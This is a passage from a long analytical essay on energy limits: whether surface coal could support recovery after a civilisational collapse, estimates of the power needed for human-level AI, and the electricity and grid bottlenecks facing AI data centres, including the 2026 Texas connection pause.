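In the same 2022 interview, Dartnell said people could still reach plenty of coal by surface mining. His Aeon essay had excluded this coal by imagining a collapse one or two centuries from now, or survivors who lived too far from a mine. Drillers, however, have already taken most of the oil that flows easily.

The United States has the best data on how much coal can be mined from the surface. According to the US Energy Information Administration, about 31% of the country's known minable coal, or roughly 130 billion tonnes, is suitable for surface mining. Global estimates are rougher, but if 30 to 40% of the world's 1.1 trillion tonnes of reserves are near the surface, that is 330 to 440 billion tonnes. Britain mined only about 4 billion tonnes between 1700 and 1870, so there is enough surface coal to repeat its industrialisation many times.

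Not all of this coal would be easy to reach. Rodriguez's example is the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850 by her figures. The mine uses enormous diggers and diesel trucks to remove tens of metres of rock and expose the seam. Survivors with shovels and horses would get far less from the same site. However, they could also mine underground, since eighteenth-century miners worked much deeper with hand tools and crude steam pumps.

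The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people should stop burning fossil fuels soon, partly so that survivors of a future collapse would have some left. He expects civilisation to recover from most catastrophes, but is much less confident that it would if fossil fuels were gone. His argument depends more on materials than on preserved knowledge, since coal would be most valuable to people who had forgotten how to build anything better than a crude steam engine.

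MacAskill also suggested buying a coal mine and leaving the coal in the ground. Halstead (2022) spent about 50 hours on the idea and talked to more than ten experts for *Should we buy coal mines*. One American mine was on sale for $7.8 million, but a buyer would need more than $100 million to cover the environmental clean-up and the coal owner's lost income. For the North Antelope Rochelle mine, the total was more than $6 billion. On federal land, which holds at least a third of American coal, a company that does not develop its mine loses the lease.

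Readers of the post replied that unprofitable mines would be far cheaper to buy. Buying them might reduce emissions, but it is a poor way to help survivors, because unprofitable coal is often hard to reach. Leases also typically last only 20 years, while a reserve for rebuilding might have to last for centuries. Burning less coal everywhere seems a more reliable way to leave some behind, and it would also limit the warming that worries Rodriguez.

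### Delay or permanent failure

Hoyle's claim is probably false for people who still have books. They could make iron with charcoal and melt scrap with hydropower, and each of these steps has worked somewhere. Rebuilding this way would be slow, and the wood supply might limit the size of the economy for generations, but a small industrial economy with electricity could keep improving its machines.

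Hoyle has a better case if the knowledge is lost too. People would then have to invent the generator without coal-fired industry, and nobody knows how likely that is. They would still have water power and magnets, and Michael Faraday's first generator, built in 1831, was a copper disc turning between the poles of a magnet. But iron would be expensive, and few people could spend their lives on experiments. The delay might last thousands of years, or never end if a bad climate also kept the population small. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to recover from collapse once or a few times, but is much less sure about many times.

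Most of the delay would come from the collapse itself. Even with unlimited coal, survivors would have to restore farming, population, trade and education before they could build computer chips. Even a simple appliance depends heavily on other industries. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials and got one that worked for 30 seconds.

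## The energy cost of machine intelligence

Some scientists have argued that a computer as capable as a person would need more power than any society could supply, so plentiful fuel would not help. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would use more than 10 TW, over half the world's present energy use, while a brain uses about 10 watts. Computers would have to become a trillion times more efficient to match the brain, which he estimated would take about 120 years.

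Stiefel and Coggan (2023) arrived at far larger numbers in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They conclude that, with present computer architectures, a machine significantly more intelligent than people is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Four numbers multiplied together

Stiefel and Coggan assume that intelligence comes from a very large number of computations, and that a machine can match a person only by carrying out computations of the same complexity at the same rate. They then multiply four numbers in what they call the Erasi equation:

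power needed = power of one brain × *f* × *G* × *s*

| Term | Value | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Power of one brain | 12 watts | Biological estimate |
| *f*, extra energy a computer needs for the same computation | 2.7 × 10¹³ times | Simulations of a mouse brain |
| *G*, number of people to match | 1 or 8 billion | People achieve most things in groups |
| *s*, margin of superiority | 3 | A chimpanzee's brain is a third the size of ours |

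A machine would need 970 TW of power to outperform one person, which is about 50 times the world's energy use. It would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts to outperform everyone alive combined, which is about 45 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The value of *f* comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulated brain tissue in great biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts and run about 30,000 times slower than real time. Simulating it in real time would take about 80 terawatts.

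Dividing 80 TW by 12 watts gives an *f* of about 6.5 × 10¹², a quarter of the published value. The published calculation seems to contain an arithmetic error, since 2.7 gigawatts is about 2 × 10⁸ times 12 watts, not 9 × 10⁸ times. The correction lowers the power needed for the one-person superintelligence to about 230 TW. That is still 12 times what the world uses, so the conclusion stands if the rest of the argument is correct.

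The choice of *G* is harder to defend. A machine could do people's jobs, or outthink any one person, without exceeding the combined intelligence of humanity. For AGI as defined here, *G* and *s* can both be 1, and the argument then depends entirely on *f*.

### Simulating neurons and doing their work

*f* is misleading because it measures how much energy a computer needs to imitate the biology of neurons. A brain also needs a lot of energy to imitate a computer. Someone who takes a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers on paper uses about 1,200 joules in the brain alone. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does a comparable multiplication with less than a trillionth of a joule. By this test the chip is more than 10¹⁵ times as efficient as the brain, which is just as misleading as the Blue Brain comparison.

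Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, replied to Krauss in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016). He noted that a computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. Neurons could probably sort quickly if they were wired for it, but human thought happens at a higher, more general level, and each step involves a great deal of underlying activity. A machine can skip most of that activity by working on a compact representation of the problem.

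The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the model includes. Sandberg cites a standard model of a neuron's electric currents that takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. A simpler model takes 13 operations and may reproduce the behaviour that matters.

He also calculated that Krauss's 10 TW would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second at the average efficiency of the computers then in use, which is more than most estimates of what a brain does. At the efficiency of a current AI server, that many operations a second would take about 160 MW. The comparison overstates the improvement, because the old average included many obsolete machines and AI chips use simpler arithmetic, but it shows how quickly this kind of power estimate goes out of date.

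Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must do the same amount of computation because clever shortcuts are not robust or flexible enough to count as intelligence. They allow that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but say this would not solve the problem. With *G* set to 1 and the arithmetic corrected, however, their equation gives a power requirement of 0.23 TW for the superintelligence, about 6% of the electricity the world generates. That is a huge amount for one machine, but that much power is already available, so the saving would nearly solve the problem.

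The brain shows that a system can think on 20 watts, but Sandberg leaves open whether the best artificial design would need much more or much less power.

### Power for one artificial worker

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, measuring computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions or multiplications of the kind AI chips perform.

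He relied most on a count of signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals pass through synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks this range also covers the processes that determine when neurons fire and most plausible models of learning. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

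A current server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts and performs up to 30 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision. Each 10¹⁵ operations a second therefore takes 0.4 kilowatts, about 20 times the power of a brain. The table applies this ratio to Carlsmith's estimates, with electricity at 10 US cents a kilowatt-hour. The last two columns show what is needed to replace the thinking in all the world's paid work, assuming 3.6 billion people each work 2,000 hours a year. About 820 million artificial workers running nonstop could cover those hours.

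| Operations per second | Power for one | Electricity per hour | Power for all paid work | Compared with world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4 watts | 0.04 cents | 3 GW | 0.1% |
| 10¹⁵ | 400 watts | 4 cents | 330 GW | 9% |
| 10¹⁷ | 40 kilowatts | 4 dollars | 33 TW | 9 times |
| 10²¹ | 400 megawatts | 40,000 dollars | 330,000 TW | 90,000 times |

At 10¹⁷ operations a second, an artificial worker would still cost less to run than most workers in rich countries earn, but there would not be enough electricity to run many of them. At 10²¹, one machine would need the output of a fair-sized power station. Someone could build it as an experiment, but it would not replace much labour. So human-level machines could exist even at the pessimistic end of Carlsmith's estimates, though energy supply could limit how many there are.

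Servers rarely reach their maximum rate, so real power use could easily be several times higher than the table suggests. A larger uncertainty is how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith warns that his estimates are rough guesses in an unsettled science, and that enough computing power is useless without software that can use it. He also notes that the brain is only one example of a system that does these tasks, so the minimum computation needed could be lower than any of his figures.

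### The Landauer limit

Physics does set a minimum energy for ordinary computing. A bit of memory holds either 0 or 1. Erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let that loss of possibilities go uncompensated, so the surroundings have to take up some heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least amount:

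energy per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This minimum applies only when information is lost. A computer that could run every step backwards would erase nothing and could in principle use less energy, but nobody has made such a machine competitive with ordinary chips.

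A computer that worked exactly at the Landauer limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second on 20 watts, the power a brain uses. Carlsmith calculates that this would allow about 10²¹ simple operations a second, a million times his central estimate for the brain. The limit is therefore far too low to rule out machines as capable as people.

The H100, a present-day AI chip, uses about 0.7 × 10⁻¹² joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 240 million times the minimum needed to erase one bit. Part of this gap comes from the circuit design, since Carlsmith's figures imply that an ordinary digital multiplier erases about 700 bits per operation. Even the minimum for erasing 700 bits is several hundred thousand times smaller than the energy the H100 uses.

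*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient chips of the present type could become. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to hold a bit reliably, and the chip also has to charge the wires that carry the signals. Moving one bit in from memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, roughly 30 times as much as a 16-bit operation. The paper tries many combinations of plausible values for the transistors, wires and voltage. Its middle estimate of the limit is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, uncertain by around a factor of five either way.

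Computers' energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years. Recent chips have roughly kept that pace. By Nvidia's specifications, an eight-chip H100 server from 2022 performs about 16 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 10 kilowatts. The 12-kilowatt server in the example performs about 1.6 times as many operations per joule. If chips reached the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second would take less than 4 watts, well below the power a brain uses.

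### Rising costs beyond human level

A user of the forum LessWrong called hippke used the Landauer limit to question whether AI could keep improving itself. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* starts from two assumptions:

1. Reversible computing is impractical, so energy costs cannot fall below roughly one euro for 10²² operations. Hippke gave this a probability of 90%.
2. Each gain in intelligence takes a more than proportional increase in computing. Splitting work between more processors never works perfectly, faster processors use disproportionately more power, and better algorithms will eventually run out. Hippke gave this about 80%.

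If both are true, a machine that runs on 1 kilowatt might need ten times the power to become slightly more intelligent. At some point nobody would pay for the next improvement, and progress would slow before it reached a singularity.

The first assumption sets a price of one euro for 10²² operations. If electricity costs 10 euro cents a kilowatt-hour, one euro pays for 36 million joules. Getting that many operations from this energy requires almost exactly the maximum efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate for chips of the present type, not the Landauer limit. At Carlsmith's central estimate, one euro would buy about 2,800 hours of human-level thought, well over a year of full-time work.

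Rising energy requirements are plausible, and hippke is probably right that improvement must slow at some point, but the post gives no reason to expect this near human level. Readers replied that evolution did not select only for intelligence, that ten doublings beyond human ability would change the world even if improvement then stopped, and that a machine with ordinary human intelligence would be transformative if it ran 1,000 times faster. Hippke answered that we don't know whether anything much more intelligent than a person can exist, which is true but is a doubt about intelligence rather than energy.

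Another reader pointed out that a brain uses only about 3 megawatt-hours by the age of 20, so physics must allow very intelligent systems to learn on a few hundred dollars' worth of electricity. Hippke replied that a child starts with the results of millions of years of evolution, encoded in DNA. This is a fair objection about what engineers can do, since they have to find their own starting point, but it does not show that physics requires as much energy as evolution used.

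Training today's models takes a lot of energy up front, but it doesn't change the order of magnitude of their lifetime energy use. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) puts answering users at up to 90% of a language model's lifetime energy use. By an older Google figure, running models accounts for about three fifths of the company's machine-learning energy. By these figures, training would add between a ninth and two thirds to the energy of running the models.

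### Energy per task

Yang and Armour (2026) measured the energy that 86 publicly available language models used to answer seven sets of test questions, in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*. One set came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which gives strong school students three hours for 15 problems. Among models that scored above 80%, the chips used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours for each correct answer. These figures exclude cooling, other server parts and idle machines, which Google has reported bring the total to about 1.7 times the energy of the chips. Applying that ratio gives a range of about 2.5 to 85 watt-hours.

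A student's brain uses about 60 watt-hours in three hours. If the student solves five of the 15 problems, a fairly typical score, that is 12 watt-hours per correct answer. The best models use less than this, and the worst use about seven times as much as the student. If Stiefel and Coggan's value of *f* were right, a computer would need about 320 terawatt-hours per correct answer, or 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year.

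They would not accept this as a test, because they say that success in a limited domain is not evidence of human-level intelligence, which must include the highest human abilities, agency and adaptation. Solving competition problems is certainly only part of thinking. But the models reach the same answers as people without using 10¹³ times the energy, so the assumption that equal results need brain-like computation is wrong for at least these problems.

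Repairing software is closer to paid work. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small language model 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source programs. The model worked as an agent, reading files, running commands and testing its changes. The whole server used about 830 watt-hours per task. Most of these faults would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. If the average is half an hour, the engineer's brain uses 10 watt-hours, about one-eightieth of what the machine uses. The electricity costs around 8 cents per task. These figures are averages per attempt, and failed attempts would raise the energy used per repaired fault.

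The server handled one task at a time and drew a lot of power while its AI chips waited for other programs to finish. When the same machine answered many simple requests at once, it used 1/63 as much energy per token, the short piece of text a model produces in one step. A busy data centre running agents could probably achieve a good part of this saving, but not all of it, because agents' work involves more reading and waiting.

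*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, published in 2026, nevertheless claims that AI is already hitting "the wall of exponential energy use" for small gains. One of its examples is that ChatGPT 3.5 uses about 700,000 dollars' worth of energy a day. That figure seems to come from an estimate of hardware costs, and electricity is usually a small part of the total cost. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 that sold for 30,000 dollars in 2023 uses only about 3,000 dollars' worth of electricity in five years. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.3% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for only part of that.

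The concern about rising energy per request has better support. Yang and Armour found that letting a model reason at length before it answers takes about 3.7 times as much energy on average. *The SIMPLE Law* reports that agents have also lengthened the typical prompt from about 1,000 tokens to 68,000. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, says that the energy use of agents remains largely unexplored and suggests measuring it per successful task.

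AI models also waste a lot of energy that could be saved. Yang and Armour found that most of the model set-ups they tested used several times as much energy as another set-up that scored at least as well, and the worst used 27 times as much. In one comparison, a model with reasoning switched on used 1,307 watt-hours, while another model without reasoning used 49 watt-hours and scored slightly higher.

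The software measurements give a rough check on the table without relying on neuroscience. If every hour of the world's paid work took about 1.7 kilowatt-hours, as an hour of the engineer's work did, the total would be about 12,000 terawatt-hours a year. That is more than a third of present electricity generation, and it excludes the energy that robots would need for physical work. Adding that much generation would take 14 years at the rate the world added it in 2025, although chips would probably become many times more efficient in the meantime.

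## Electricity for AI data centres

The world probably already generates enough electricity to run a great many human-level machines, but that electricity has to reach particular data centres. According to the construction claim, this will take too long. Spending on computing clusters now provides some evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies alone will spend about $670 billion on them in 2026, or 2% of the country's GDP.

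### A small share of the world's electricity, in a few places

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 17% from roughly 415 in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Those built mainly for AI used 50% more than in 2024. The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of world electricity demand. Despite a year of soaring investment, this is close to the 945 terawatt-hours it had projected a year earlier in *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*.

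These amounts are small compared with the growth in supply. Data centres would need about 93 terawatt-hours more each year to reach 950, and world supply grew by 855 in 2025. Solar power added 600 terawatt-hours that year, which would cover all the growth in data centre demand that the IEA expects by 2030, although other users want that electricity too.

Forecasts of data-centre demand have also tended to be too high. In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* quotes a recent estimate that data centres could use 1,050 terawatt-hours by 2026, a level that would have required them to more than double their consumption in a single year.

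The main difficulty in powering data centres is that they cluster in a few places, which world totals don't show, as Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) points out. The largest AI site in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 came next with 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

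Epoch AI estimates these figures partly from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures exclude the power used for cooling, which typically adds 20 to 40% at peak.

The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that pace it would reach about 3.6 gigawatts by mid-2028, but the largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date, which Microsoft is building in Wisconsin, would have only 2.3. This may be an early sign of a slowdown. It may also just mean that construction has not yet started on the site that will hold the record in 2028. The list leaves out such sites, and companies can take a large one from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

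### Fuel and delivery

A company can therefore add as much demand as a city at one point on the grid in less than two years. Meeting the expected growth in US demand would require the country to produce about 10 to 20% more gas, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*. New export terminals will need a similar amount of extra gas. The center considers both increases technically feasible and sees the main obstacles as institutional and regulatory.

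Connecting to the grid takes much longer. Before a new power station or data centre can join an American grid, the grid operator simulates how electricity would flow at times of peak demand. If the new connection would overload a line or transformer, the operator quotes the developer a price for building a bigger one, and the developer decides whether to continue. Many withdraw at this point. Each withdrawal can change the results for projects later in the queue, which the operator may then have to simulate again.

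Power plant developers have paid very little to join the queue for a grid connection, so some apply for several locations at once or before they have any customers. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). The median power plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centres join a separate queue with a similar backlog.

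Equipment is scarce as well. A gas power station usually takes two to five years to build, and a reactor or a long transmission line takes five to ten. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, more than manufacturers could easily meet. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts turbines, transformers, grid connections and new lines as bottlenecks on a timescale of up to six years.

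These delays have already raised prices. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions to make sure that enough power stations will be available in future. The auction cost $14.7 billion in 2025, up from $2.2 billion the year before, and PJM still could not buy as much capacity as it expected to need. Many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting in its connection queue for five years or more. Works in Progress reports that the auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of these projects had been connected.

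### The Texas pause

Texas has cheap gas, strong winds and a grid operator, ERCOT, that connects power stations faster than any other in the United States. ERCOT lets them start before all the necessary grid upgrades are complete if they agree to cut their output when lines are full. Any delay in powering data centres in Texas is therefore unlikely to be caused by a shortage of energy.

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to ERCOT's grid and told regulators to connect no more until it was finished. The same day, ERCOT stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 megawatts or more and postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of large new users, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts,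 about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand, set twelve days before the order, was 91 gigawatts, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

Most of the 474 gigawatts will probably never exist. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from Batch Zero and conditionally put 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top tier. Even those 204 projects would raise record demand by nearly three quarters.

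The order probably did not apply to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to ERCOT, or to those in the roughly 50 Texas counties on other grids, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). For seven weeks, developers could therefore still proceed by using their own gas generators. On 21 September Abbott largely removed that option by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres too. Gas generators need air pollution permits, so a site exempt from the grid pause could still have to wait.

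The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November. The first appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. In early December, ERCOT planned to finish the audit by the 10th and present it to the commission on the 17th (KEDT, 2026, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*). Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor in January, has promised her own moratorium.

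A four-month delay is less than half the time in which the largest site's power has been doubling, and some building continued despite it. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of Abilene's eight buildings came online around 1 November, although Oracle, which is delivering them, has not confirmed this. Kern observes that the Texas projects actually under construction tend to have their own power and a customer. The delay was therefore probably shorter than four months for the most advanced sites and longer for those that had just joined the queue.

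A moratorium lasting several years in several states would be more serious. New York had already begun a year-long halt in July, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Abbott's stated reasons included grid reliability, water supplies, household bills and companies' failure to disclose what they would use. Larger gas reserves would not have addressed any of these concerns.

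### Generating power on site

xAI, Musk's AI company, opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024 when the grid could reportedly supply it with only 8 megawatts. Instead of waiting for the local utility to upgrade its lines, the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Other companies have followed. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, present on-site gas as the industry's main answer to slow grids.

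An on-site power plant has to keep supplying electricity when one of its generators fails, and it has to follow the demand of AI servers, which can swing by more than half of their rated power within a second. The IEA calculates that developers therefore need to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses. They also need turbines, which are in short supply, so building on site may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection. Only about a fifth of the planned American on-site power projects show signs of construction. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. If it supplied that much power nonstop, it would cover between a quarter and a half of the growth the IEA projects in data centres' electricity use.

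Batteries can absorb the sudden swings, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030. With enough solar panels, batteries could also replace the turbines, and the site would not need a grid connection. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt day and night would need about 25 square kilometres of panels in a sunny place, and perhaps 80 square kilometres of land including gaps between the rows and spare panels for cloudy weather.

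### Using the grid's spare capacity

Grid operators build for the few hours in the year when demand is highest, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated that American grids could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut back during those hours, giving up 0.25% of their electricity over a year. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours. If they cut back slightly more, the grids could serve roughly 100 gigawatts, which the Council on Foreign Relations notes is more than the entire American nuclear fleet supplies.

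This looks like a very good trade for a data centre's owner, since losing 22 hours a year costs far less than opening a year late. A 2025 Texas law already requires large new users to accept disconnection in emergencies. But the Duke estimate compares supply and demand across whole regions, so a site may still have to wait if the power line to it is too small.

### Reactors, other countries and space

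In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to a $16 billion deal to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor would supply about enough electricity for one data centre the size of the one in Abilene, and few other closed plants could reopen, as Mother Jones (2025) pointed out. Amazon and Google have invested in small reactors of new designs, which were then still years away.

Companies can also build abroad. About 75% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers was in the United States in 2025, and 15% was in China, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. One campus planned in the United Arab Emirates would have 5 gigawatts, about five times as much as New Carlisle has now, by Epoch AI's figures. But the Gulf has looked less attractive since the war there began, and the IEA reports that data centres in conflict zones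 have become targets.

Training a single model across several sites would let a developer use the spare power at each one. In October 2025 Epoch AI illustrated how a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, could share a 10-gigawatt training run. It expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to splitting training this way.

Google is exploring putting data centres in orbit, according to Works in Progress. In an orbit with almost constant sunlight, a panel receives nearly seven times as much energy as at a good site on the ground. Under 4 square kilometres of ordinary panels could therefore supply 1 gigawatt around the clock, without a grid connection.

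Getting rid of the heat is harder, because in a vacuum the chips can only radiate it away. A flat radiator at room temperature gives off at most about 900 watts per square metre, counting both faces, so a 1-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator. If the whole data centre weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt, which is only a guess, it would weigh 20,000 tonnes. Launching it would take 200 flights of a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes. Chips that failed in orbit would also be hard to replace. Orbital data centres might become useful if launches get cheap enough, but they are unlikely to relieve the shortages of the next few years.

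### Power, money and memory chips

Heads of AI companies say they are short of power. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that every future data centre will be limited by power, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". Companies have an interest in saying power is short when they want permits, but they also have direct knowledge of the supply because they are trying to buy electricity.

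AI companies want much more electricity than forecasters expect data centres to use. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* counts more than 80 gigawatts of American data centres that could open by 2030 and use over 800 terawatt-hours a year. This is nearly as much as the IEA expects data centres worldwide to use, probably because the IEA assumes that bottlenecks will delay or stop many projects.

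Epoch AI now puts less emphasis on power as a constraint on AI. Its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* identified power as the constraint likely to limit scaling first, followed by chip manufacturing. In December 2025, however, four Epoch AI researchers argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. *The real bottleneck*, by the blogger fullmetalresearcher, cites their article and similarly argues that companies spending enormous sums on chips can afford to pay extra for reliable electricity, whether from gas, solar or a more flexible grid.

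Five years of electricity for an H100 costs only about a tenth as much as the chip, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by just 9%. Few other electricity users could tolerate a doubled price, so AI companies can outbid almost all of them and can afford ways of generating power that would be too expensive for an aluminium smelter.

Paying more helps less when there is a queue. A company can pay double for a turbine and still have to wait for a factory to make it, and when regulators have stopped issuing permits there may be nothing to buy. Outbidding other users can also raise their bills, one of the grievances in Texas. Epoch AI's researchers are therefore probably right over a period of several years, since high prices lead to new factories and power stations, but they are less likely to be right about any particular year.

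AI data centres also face shortages of components. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data very quickly, and the IEA expects a shortage of it to last until at least the end of 2027. The factories that join memory and processors into one package are another bottleneck. Because of these shortages, an extra gigawatt of power would not necessarily let data centres run a gigawatt more of AI hardware.

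Bottlenecks may explain why the IEA's forecast for 2030 barely changed, even though it expects the largest companies to invest 75% more in 2026 than in 2025. Its analysts say the bottlenecks make the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but they still expect the electricity used by AI data centres to triple in five years.

### How much delay a freeze would cause

If none of the remedies worked and the power available to the largest AI clusters stopped growing, their owners could still replace old chips with more efficient ones, so performance would keep rising, but more slowly.

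A survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers found that the performance of the leading ones grew about 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. PYMNTS reports the two components: each year the clusters had 1.6 times as many chips, and the chips were 1.6 times as fast. The power they needed doubled every year. Performance per watt therefore grew by 2.5 ÷ 2.0, or 1.25 times a year, and this is all that remains if power is frozen. The time to a tenfold gain is

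years = ln 10 ÷ ln(growth factor per year)

which gives 2.5 years at a factor of 2.5 and 10.3 years at a factor of 1.25. On this calculation, a freeze would cost almost eight years.

Developers also find better algorithms, which get the same result with less computing. A common estimate is that these cut the computing needed by a factor of 3 each year. Including this raises annual growth to a factor of 7.5 with more power and 3.75 without. The tenfold gain then takes 1.1 years with more power and 1.7 years without, which shortens the delay to about seven months.

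Hardware efficiency has improved faster since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months and its power every ten months, which implies that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The table repeats the calculation with these rates and includes a milder case in which power grows by half each year, as the consumption of AI data centres did in 2025.

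| Years to a tenfold gain | Power grows as before | Power grows 1.5 times a year | Power frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, 2019–2025 rates | 2.5 | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| With better algorithms, 2019–2025 rates | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Hardware only, rates since 2024 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| With better algorithms, rates since 2024 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Both ways of calculating the delay are simplifications. Counting only hardware ignores better algorithms, which have probably mattered more than chip efficiency. Counting algorithms at their full rate assumes that they would improve just as fast if computing grew slowly, which is doubtful. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on the same chips, and some improvements only help in very large models. If a freeze on power halved the yearly gain from algorithms to a factor of 1.5, the tenfold gain would take 3.7 years at the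 older rates, and the delay would be two and a half years instead of seven months.

Nobody knows whether AGI needs ten times the effective computing of today's largest clusters, a thousand times, or less than they already provide. While the freeze lasted, each further factor of ten would add another delay of the same length. A complete freeze is very unlikely, though, because sites twice as large as today's are already under construction. In the milder case, where algorithms improve at their full rate, each factor of ten arrives only about two months late.

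Slow construction would matter more if AGI were further away. The world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If that grew by half every year, they would need roughly 114 gigawatts more in 2031 alone. All the generation the world added in 2025 averages about 98 gigawatts. AI companies can take a rising share of new electricity for a few years, but after that their computing can grow quickly only if chips become more efficient or the world builds power stations much faster.

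## How far oil, gas and coal could carry a fully automated economy

Building power stations is slow partly because people have to do it. If AGI could also operate robots, the robots could build power stations, mines and more robots, and the number of human workers would no longer limit construction. Energy might still limit it, either because fuel ran out or because each new power station took too much energy and equipment to build.

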